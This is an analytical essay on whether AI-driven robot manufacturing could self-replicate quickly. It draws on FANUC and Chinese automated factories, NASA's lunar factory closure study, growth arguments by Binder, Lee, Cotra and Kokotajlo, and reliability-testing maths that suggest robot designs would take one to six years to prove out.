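In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory in which robots would make other robots. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), it was expected to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, were supposed to produce $300 million worth. Freitas and Zachary predicted a feedback loop in which robots built by robots would be cheaper, so companies would buy more of them and automate further. Today's forecasts of an industrial explosion rest on much the same argument, which Freitas and Zachary applied to industrial arms.

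FANUC (2026) describes assembly lines where large numbers of its robots build more robots, which are then tested automatically. Other FANUC factories cast, press, mould, machine and paint the parts. The machining cells run without staff for long periods, including nights and weekends, according to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. People still help assemble spindles and heavy units for the company's machine tools and moulding machines. A self-copying network would need those machines as much as it would need robot arms.

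When FANUC built its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 a month in plants where thousands of robots worked, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. If 5,000 robots did that work, each helped make about 19 new robots a year, far more than any growth forecast requires. But this counts only the last steps of production, because steel, chips, electricity and buildings come from outside. Most of the new arms are also used to make cars and electronics instead of more arms. World production of arms still takes about eight years to double.

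FANUC could have built 11,000 robots a month at the time, but it didn't have enough orders. A customer who buys an arm also has to find a suitable job for it and prepare the workplace, and that has limited the spread of arms more than the difficulty of making them has.

### Plants with almost nobody inside

Some Chinese factories have gone further than FANUC's early customers could. 武 and 洪 (2026) report in *探访“黑灯工厂* that at Shenyang Machine Tool, driverless carts deliver metal parts to more than ten large machining centres, where arms pick them up and clamp them in place. Workers used to load the machines by hand, and each could look after one or two at most. The company has converted three workshops into "dark factories", which can run with the lights off. An AI system there raises the alarm if it detects someone smoking, so people evidently still come in. 武 and 洪 also visited an ore-processing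 plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, where robots inspect and sweep around two huge grinding mills while staff run everything from a control room two kilometres away.

The electronics company Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing runs day and night without production workers on the floor, according to *‘So much to learn from China!’ Harsh Goenka reacts to Xiaomi’s robot* (2026). *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026) reports that software there has cut the time needed to clear a fault from two hours to three minutes. If a line had one fault for every 24 hours of running, the faster repairs would raise the share of time it runs from 92% to 99.8%. But phones are close to ideal for automation because they are small, light and identical, and Xiaomi makes millions of them.

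Car production is harder to automate. The Star's *China has an army of robots on its side in the tariff war* (2025) describes a Zeekr car factory in Ningbo that opened with 500 robots and had 820 four years later. Robot carts carry aluminium to the furnace, and hundreds of robot arms weld the bodies in an area that can run without workers. But people fit wiring harnesses, drive forklifts and check quality. Before a car is painted, workers run gloved hands over the body and sand away tiny flaws.

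SpaceDaily puts the factory's workforce at around 2,500, while *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people* gives 1,700 and compares it with over 6,000 at Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, which makes roughly as many cars. So one of the most automated car factories in the world needs between 28% and 42% as many workers as an older one. That is a big reduction, even if the two plants don't do exactly the same work, but the factory still needs well over a thousand people.

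Xiaomi's car plant is 91% automated, according to El Plural's *Un coche cada 76 segundos* (2026). But that figure doesn't measure how many hours of work the other 9% takes, and the steps that engineers leave to people are probably the slow and awkward ones.

### Why arms haven't taken over all manual work

The cost of setting up an arm for a new job depends little on how many products the arm will make. Suppose engineers charge $100,000 to program an arm, build its tools and arrange its workplace. That adds 10 cents to each part if the arm handles a million parts, but $100 if it handles a thousand, in which case a person would be cheaper.

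Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and 254,000 of them (72%) went to makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery, according to IFR figures in China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Many of these companies make the same thing for years, which small workshops and repair shops rarely do.

An arm that follows a fixed program also moves to where a part should be, whether or not the part is there. Somebody therefore has to install trays, feeders or clamps that present every part in the same position. This works well for a steel panel but badly for a wiring harness, which changes shape each time someone picks it up.

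AI is reducing both problems. A man who runs an 11-person oven workshop in Guangzhou told reporters that he was about to pay $40,000 for an arm with a camera that learns a weld by watching a worker. Four years earlier, he would have had to buy a similar system from a foreign company for nearly $140,000. In a TCL television factory, a robot with 3D vision now connects signal ports, which workers used to do by hand. The robot has helped raise the share of products that pass inspection to 99.8%, according to a company engineer quoted in Guangming Online's *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (2026). Companies are buying mobile manipulators too. A car-parts maker in Mianyang bought nearly 100 two-armed wheeled robots from AgiBot, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025).

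These cases are the best support for Binder's view that poor control, rather than poor hardware, has held arms back. An AGI could write robot programs for almost nothing, and that alone might put arms into thousands of jobs that don't justify an engineer's fee today. Customers would welcome this, since IFR (2025) finds that they want systems that staff with little technical background can install quickly. The AGI would still need someone to make the grippers and trays, bolt everything down and test it.

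Repair is a worse fit for arms. FANUC offers more than 16,000 kinds of repair, keeps over 17,000 types of spare part and has fixed 2.1 million items. This is strong evidence of a mature design, because the company knows how its products break. But the average is only about 130 repairs of each kind. Nobody sets up an arm for a job that comes up 130 times over many years, often in a different customer's building.

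### Closure and the last few per cent

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that a NASA team designed in the summer of 1980 to copy itself on the Moon without people. One version would start from a 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops and assembly robots. The seed would turn lunar soil into another 100 tons of equipment each working year. If the factory doubled each year, it would be 512 times its original size after ten working years, including one for setup.

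The design depended on closure, the share of its own needs that the factory could meet. The study's *Feasibility* section divided closure into matter, energy and information. A closed factory can make all its own parts and materials, power itself, and control every process. AGI would mainly help with control.

Making all the parts is difficult because a machine added to fill one gap can open another. If the factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a grinding machine, which needs grinding wheels, which need a kiln. Suppose a factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average *m* new kinds. The total is then

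*N* + *mN* + *m*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. With 1,000 kinds of part to begin with, the factory ends up with 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, but 100,000 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA team found no reason in principle why a real factory couldn't stay below 1, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. These were light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

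The NASA team calculated what it would cost to do without imported materials. For each chemical element, the amount of soil that the factory must process per kilogram of product is

*R* = *O*/(*EI*)

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, assumed to be 93%. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a product that is half iron needs only about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up just 14.4 parts per million. If 1% of the product is copper, the factory has to dig through about 750 kg of soil to get it.

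The whole factory's *R* depends on its scarcest element. With 84 elements, about as many as US industry used, full closure requires 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product. A factory redesigned to use only 18 elements needs 45 kg. But all the designs pass 90% closure at 14 kg or less. The last tenth therefore requires up to several hundred times as much digging as the first nine-tenths, and the team concluded that importing it might be cheaper.

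Those numbers don't apply on Earth, which has rich ores and a complete industry. That industry already makes all of its own machines, as long as people run it. It lacks closure in tasks, and the last few per cent of tasks are hard to automate for a similar reason. Each is rare, so a special machine built for it would stand idle most of the time and still need maintenance. It makes more sense to give hundreds of rare tasks to one worker who can do them all. People do this work now, and general-purpose robots are an attempt to build a machine that can do it too.

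The NASA team proposed testing self-copying in four phases. First, a robot would assemble a working copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, the robot would also build other products. In the third phase, the robots would get only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, only ore and soil. FANUC's factories do much of the first three phases, with people doing the remaining work, but depend on outside mines and smelters for the fourth. Later research has instead tried to shrink the list of vitamin parts. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery argues that 3D-printed motors and electronics could make a self-replicating machine possible, but says the technology is still under development.

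### People as the general-purpose workers

In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI directs people to do the physical work that machines can't. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each job, give advice on the spot and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect on physical output from three factors.

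| Change | Effect on output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People move out of office jobs that AI has taken over |

These factors multiply to 12, which the two round to about ten while stressing how uncertain each factor is. Ten is probably too high. Top firms presumably owe some of their lead to better workers, so multiplying the factors would count that gain twice. If all of the first factor were already part of the second, the total would be six. Some of the top firms' lead must also come from better machines, which an AI can't supply just by giving instructions. And doubling the number of workers doubles output only if they have enough machines, although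 extra shifts would help.

Even a threefold gain would be enormous by historical standards, and it would require no new robot. But it would happen only once, because the number of people can't double every year.

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He is less sure that the AI would know what to tell them. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks it might take decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. In NASA's terms, that would be a gap in information closure. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI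 could work out the rest by experimenting.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that people could do the last 5% of tasks while production grew 20-fold. This follows from a simple formula. If people have to do a share *h* of the work and their total hours are fixed, output can rise to 1/*h* times its present level before labour runs out. The same formula applies to vitamin parts. If 4% of a factory has to come from outside and the supply is fixed, the factory can be at most 25 times the size of one that gets everything from outside.

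| Share of work that people still do | Maximum rise in output | Doublings before labour runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

At Binder's growth rate of about one doubling a year, the last column also shows roughly how many years pass before labour runs short. If people do 5% of the work, AI would have a little over four years to automate that 5%, which Binder thinks would probably be enough.

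Lee makes the best objection to this, although he was answering Cotra, who had asked whether a few thousand people could support a large population of AIs if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the leftover tasks are scattered. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building to connect a fibre, or be at a particular mine in Chile when something goes wrong. A robot that does 99% of a job saves no labour if a person has to wait beside it to do the other 1%.

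If waiting and travelling leave people only a fraction *q* of their paid hours for the tasks themselves, the limit falls from 1/*h* to *q*/*h*. With *h* at 5% and *q* at 25%, output could rise five-fold instead of 20-fold, and labour would run short after 2.3 doublings.

But growth would also reduce the time workers spend waiting. An electrician who stands by for faults at a mine with ten machines would be much busier at one with a hundred, and Ansteel's control room shows that at least some of the work can be done remotely. An economy that builds most of its factories from scratch could also put them close together. Lee's estimate of tens of millions of workers would rule out the scenario Cotra asked about, but that is only about 1% of the world's workers, so it is compatible with Binder's 20-fold growth.

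A bigger problem for Binder is that proven machines haven't brought the human share anywhere near 5%. Zeekr's factory needs less labour than Nissan's, but if the whole economy made the same cut, output could rise by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5, which is less than two doublings. Better direction by AI would raise that limit. But car-making is one of the easiest industries to automate, and construction, which makes up nearly a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, is much harder. A self-driving excavator can dig a new factory's foundations, but people still have to install the pipes and cables.

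## How long would AI need to finish the design?

Guesses range from about six months to 20 years, but they cover different parts of the work. One of the shortest comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He imagines giving a superintelligence (an AI well beyond the best human experts) the blueprints and prototypes of today's humanoids, plus two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford. He guesses that within a week it could plan how to refit existing factories to make about a million slightly improved robots a year, and that carrying out the plan would take six months. He also expects a robot economy "in months" by converting car factories, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast interview.

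In his conversation with Cotra, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He doesn't think anyone is close to having that prototype.

Most of Lee's 10 to 20 years could be spent on manufacturing. If makers built 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million in total and almost 17 to build a billion. Lee gives no figure for finishing the design. Kokotajlo starts from an earlier stage, with robots that can't yet do the work, and allows a week for improving them.

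Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence would need far less on-the-job experience than a human company. He also notes that SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical limits. This gap is a good reason not to treat today's timetables as the fastest possible. But SpaceX got its speed partly by flying test rockets and losing many of them, so its history suggests that a new machine needs a lot of testing.

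Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. The $100,000 robot that works at half speed for half the hours costs about 13 times as much per hour of work as Binder assumes. Closing that gap would take 3.7 doublings, or about 4 to 15 years at the present pace. AI would shorten this by an amount that depends on how much of the work is thinking.

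### Which work would go faster

Suppose a project would take people *T* years, and a share *p* of that time is thinking that AI can do *k* times as fast. If the rest is physical work at its old speed, the project takes

*T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

If thinking takes up 60% of a five-year project, an AI that thinks ten times as fast would shorten the project to 2.3 years, and one that thinks 1,000 times as fast would shorten it to about two. Beyond a certain point, a smarter AI helps mainly by choosing better experiments, so that the project needs fewer of them.

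The work left on a general-purpose robot is control software, mechanical design, life testing, factory tooling, and finding suppliers who can make the parts consistently.

Development of control software should speed up the most. Developers of legged robots already train walking policies largely in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. Simulators model cloth, cables and tight-fitting parts less accurately, but an AGI could improve them by comparing their predictions with recordings from real robots. It could also test a policy quickly. At one cycle a minute, 100 robots would take only five hours to complete the 30,000 cycles without a failure needed to show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. Testing 10,000 factory tasks to the same standard would take about three weeks with 10,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids AgiBot had built by March 2026.

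AI could also search through thousands of gear and wrist designs before anyone builds one. But its calculations would be only as accurate as the measurements they use, and nobody has measured how a new finger cable behaves after a million bends. Figure learned about its robots' weak forearms by running the robots at BMW. A better designer would need fewer prototypes, but probably more than one. Five rounds of prototypes would take five months if each round took a month, or two and a half years if each took six months.

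Lee suggests that engineers might need a different kind of technology. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Human fingers also heal, unlike steel and plastic. If a durable robot hand needed something similar, he thinks it could take decades. Cotra replies that a very capable AI might skip ahead to machines inspired by biology. A factory robot could use something much simpler, replacing its worn fingertips the way factories already replace worn drill bits.

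Tooling means the moulds, cutting machines and assembly lines that make one particular design. Epoch AI notes that putting up the building is the less important part of making a factory. Its owners also have to install and check precision equipment, develop the process and train workers. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Other American refits have taken as little as six months, so Kokotajlo's six months is reasonable for the refit alone, but it leaves no time to discover faults in the design, such as a wrist that wears out.

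Suppliers would also be a problem for his plan, because building a million humanoids a year like Epoch AI's basic robot would take twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes. Epoch AI thinks a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, but expects shortages to ease noticeably only after the first year or so. An AGI could negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once and check every measurement they send, but each supplier would still have to buy machines, make several batches and show that the last batch is as good as the first.

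### Ten days or fourteen months

Extra intelligence helps least with life testing. How long the testing takes depends on whether the robots break at random or wear out.

Suppose first that breakdowns happen at random, so that an old robot is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. If the mean time between failures is *M* hours, the chance of no failure in *T* hours of testing is e^(−*T*/*M*). NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US government's measurement institute, uses this to calculate how long a test must run. For 90% confidence with no failures, the chance of a robot that only just meets the target getting through the test must be 10%, which gives

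*T* = *M* ln 10 ≈ 2.3*M*

To show a mean time between failures of at least 10,000 hours, testers therefore need 23,000 robot-hours without a failure. Since age doesn't matter, they can add up the hours from different robots. With 100 robots running day and night, the test takes just under ten days.

Such a short test often rejects good robots. A design that averages 20,000 hours between failures, twice the target, has only a 32% chance of running 23,000 hours without one. Testers can reject fewer good robots by allowing some failures and running the test for longer. The first two columns below apply NIST's factors for 90% confidence to a target of 10,000 hours.

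| Failures allowed | Robot-hours needed | Time with 100 robots | Chance that a 20,000-hour design passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,000 | 10 days | 32% |
| 1 | 38,900 | 16 days | 42% |
| 4 | 79,900 | 33 days | 63% |
| 10 | 154,000 | 64 days | 84% |

Even the longest of these tests takes only about two months, and a company with 1,000 robots could finish it in a week.

Wear is different, because gears, cables and seals become more likely to fail as they age. Engineers often describe this with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age *t* is

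*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*t*/*a*)^*b*)

Here *a* sets the typical life and *b* sets how sharply failures bunch around it. If *b* is 1, failures are random. If a type of gearbox has *a* = 10,000 hours and *b* = 4, 63% will have failed by 10,000 hours, but fewer than one in three million by 230 hours. A ten-day test of 100 robots would almost certainly show no gearbox failures.

Testers have to run some robots for about 10,000 hours, or 14 months without a break, to see the wear. They could measure it more precisely with a thousand robots than with ten, but each robot would still take as long to wear. NIST warns that estimates based on fewer than five failures are often very inaccurate and suggests observing at least ten, so testers also can't stop at the first broken gearbox.

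A working life of 10,000 hours is a modest target. A robot that lasts that long, works around the clock and contributes one new robot a year would contribute only 1.14 before wearing out, barely enough for growth. At normal wear rates, testing the five-year life that Agility assumes for Digit 5 would take about five years.

### Making parts age faster

Engineers rarely wait that long, because they can often speed up wear. The easiest way is to use the product more. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of a washing machine that runs six hours a week at home. A laboratory that runs it continuously can test it 28 times as fast.

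Testing around the clock saves time for robots that will work a single shift. A 10,000-hour test covers almost five years of 40-hour weeks, so a maker could satisfy an ordinary factory customer fairly soon. But in the forecasts of fast growth, robots work day and night. A test can't run for more hours a day than that, and as ReliaSoft notes, makers of products in continuous use have to stress them more heavily instead.

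Testers can raise the load, temperature or voltage above its normal level and calculate back to normal use. For many kinds of stress, life falls as a power of the stress:

life at normal stress = life in the test × (test stress / normal stress)^*n*

If *n* is 3, a gearbox running at twice its usual load wears out eight times as fast, so 14 months of wear takes about 52 days. It takes 104 days if *n* is 2, and only 26 if *n* is 4. Testers have to find *n* by running parts at several loads, and a small error in it can change the estimated lifetime substantially. In one example from Escobar and Meeker (2007), raising the electrical stress on insulation by about 40% shortens its life by a factor of 11 if the exponent is 7, 23 if it is 9, and 46 if it is 11.

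Tests of some parts are easy to speed up. NIST reports that tests for one type of microchip failure can run several hundred to several thousand times as fast as normal use. Tests of gears and cables are unlikely to run nearly that fast, because too much stress makes parts fail in ways they never would in service. Escobar and Meeker describe magnet insulation that failed in a new way at the highest voltage, probably because heat built up. Engineers testing light-emitting diodes at first included results from the harshest conditions and got physically impossible estimates of working life. An overloaded robot joint might similarly overheat its grease and break for a reason unrelated to ordinary wear.

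The choice of formula can matter even more than the exponent. Escobar and Meeker report a study of metal springs in which testers stopped after 5 million cycles and had to extrapolate to much gentler use. With one formula, 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles. With another, which was less likely given the data but still possible, 10% would fail by 84 million. The engineers favoured the first because they had seen the same kind of failure in similar materials. An AGI could draw on every published fatigue test, which would help a lot with steel springs but much less with a tiny finger gear that nobody has made before.

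Accelerated tests also usually cover one part and one cause of failure at a time. An AI could run separate tests for gears, cables, seals and artificial skin in parallel. But some problems would appear only in the complete robot, such as a motor slowly hardening the cable beside it.

Testers can also estimate a part's life by measuring wear before it breaks. None of the diodes failed during their test, but the engineers tracked how quickly each one dimmed and estimated when it would fall to 60% of its original brightness. A robot could measure the growing play in its gears. If the play used up a tenth of its allowance in the first 1,000 hours, those six weeks of testing would give a rough estimate of the gearbox's life. This works for steady wear but not for a crack that grows unnoticed until the part snaps.

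Good background knowledge also shortens tests, though perhaps only modestly. In a NIST example, engineers who start with a reasonable estimate of a machine's reliability can cut the required test by 18%, from 2,140 hours to 1,756. A superintelligence could start with a much better estimate, but the customer would have to trust it, and the usual way to earn that trust is to have made similar predictions that tests confirmed.

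These tests only measure a design. Improving it takes longer, because engineers have to find each fault, change the part and run the robot again. In NIST's rule of thumb, the mean time between failures grows with total test hours raised to a power of 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, making a robot ten times as reliable takes 100 times as many test hours. At 0.3, which NIST recommends for systems with many new parts and possibly unknown causes of failure, it takes about 2,150 times as many. Optimus fits that description well, since Musk says every part in it is new.

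Suppose a robot fails once every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing. Getting it to run 1,000 hours between failures would take a total of 100,000 to 2.15 million test hours. A thousand robots could complete those hours in four days to three months, plus the time needed to make and fit the improved parts. The rule comes from human engineering teams, and an AI that found the right fix after the first failure would need less testing than it predicts.

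### Scientists, taxis and delivery robots

Scientists may already be running into the limits that robot engineers would face. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saves them almost seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research, but the bottleneck is now physical experiments and checking results. They report a backlog of untested hypotheses and spend substantial time verifying AI's output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming.

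The survey relies on scientists' self-reports, and the AI they use can't run a whole laboratory. Robot makers also have an advantage over most scientists, because the robots they test can do much of the lab work. A robot can open and close its own hand a million times with nobody in the room. So a shortage of technicians would hold back robot testing less than it holds back biology, but the 14 months of wear would take just as long.

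Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a robot policy that has to deal with rare events. Waymo, Lee's example of how hard it is to get beyond 99% reliability, now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). But on November 11, 2026, California barred its cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state's regulator acted because the cars kept entering construction zones after the company had taken corrective measures.

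A decade after reaching 99%, Waymo was still finding unusual situations that its software handled badly. Factory robots should have an easier time, because their mistakes usually ruin a part instead of endangering a stranger, and a factory owner can remove a confusing situation by, for example, moving a shelf. An AGI would presumably also find and fix mistakes faster than Waymo's engineers did. Waymo's experience is a better guide to repair and construction, where the robot has to go wherever the job is.

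Lee also describes Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years ago, they worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects the reason is a mix of reliability engineering, maintenance work and low profits, rather than the lack of a major breakthrough. AGI could help with the engineering and some of the maintenance, and a robot that replaced a factory worker would earn much more than one that delivers lunch.

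### A rough timetable

The table lists the physical steps in order, assuming that the AI can do any engineering job done at a desk and improves the control software during these steps. The durations are illustrations based on the figures above, not forecasts.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of prototypes | 5 months | 30 months |
| Test for wear | 2 months, with accelerated tests | 14 months |
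| Refit or build factories and expand suppliers | 6 months | 24 months |
| Total | 13 months | 5 years and 8 months |

If the wear test uncovers a serious fault, the AI has to build and test another prototype, which adds three months in the fast case and 20 in the slow one. Getting from today's robots to the first large factory making a proven one therefore seems more likely to take one to six years than six months. If the hand needs a new kind of material, it could take more than six years.

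Kokotajlo's schedule would be possible if the AI started refitting factories before it had finished testing. Companies already do this. Tesla, for example, has installed most of a production line for a robot whose hands it is still redesigning. Overlapping the steps saves months if the design is sound, but otherwise the factories will have been making faulty robots.

### Does an unfinished design slow growth or only postpone it?

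Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. Binder also expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers. The same reasoning can apply to an unfinished robot. If AI needs three years to finish it and the economy then doubles every year, growth follows the same curve as it would if the robot were already finished, but three years later.

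A lower growth rate, unlike a late start, adds more delay with every doubling. Compare an economy that starts five years late and doubles every year with one that starts on time and doubles every 18 months. The late starter reaches 32 times its original size after 10 years, and the other does so after seven and a half. Both reach about 1,000 times their original size after 15 years. The late starter then reaches a million times its original size five years before the other.

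An unfinished design could lower the growth rate because every copy has the same faults. Suppose the stock of robots doubles every year and a wrist gear wears out after 14 months. By the time the first batch fails, there are 2.2 times as many robots as when that batch was built, all with the bad gear. If the stock doubled every six months, as humanoid production has been doing, there would be five times as many.

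A fault shared across a fleet can quickly affect all of it. California's freeway ban on Waymo applied only in that state, but Potter reports that the company took its cars off freeways in every market. A software fix can spread just as fast, but a bad gear has to be removed from each robot separately.

Such a repair would take little labour. If replacing a gear took two hours, fixing 10 million robots would take 20 million hours, which about 2,300 robots could do in a year of continuous work. Getting the parts would be harder. Ten million strain-wave reducers is most of the world's current annual output, and each one used in a repair would be unavailable for a new robot.

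A redesign can also make moulds, cutting tools and parts of the assembly line useless. Suppose the stock of robots doubles every year, but after every two years of growth the makers stop for six months to retool. The average doubling time rises from 12 months to 15. If they also have to scrap a quarter of the robots each time, it rises to 19 months. The tools would cost little, since making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Most of the loss would come from other factories without robots to run them.

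Growth would stay this slow only if serious faults kept appearing at the same rate. That seems unlikely, because makers usually change a product less often once they have found a design that works, as Ford did with the Model T. If the first five redesigns take six months each and later ones take almost no time, the total delay is two and a half years. Over many doublings, that would only postpone growth, so Binder is probably right about the long run, but during the first few it would look much more like slow growth.

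Even a short delay could leave a maker far behind its competitors. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, a company or country that waited 14 months for a wear test would end up less than half the size of a rival that skipped the test and got lucky. Competition would therefore push makers to copy robots before they knew how long the robots last, which is when a shared fault does the most damage.
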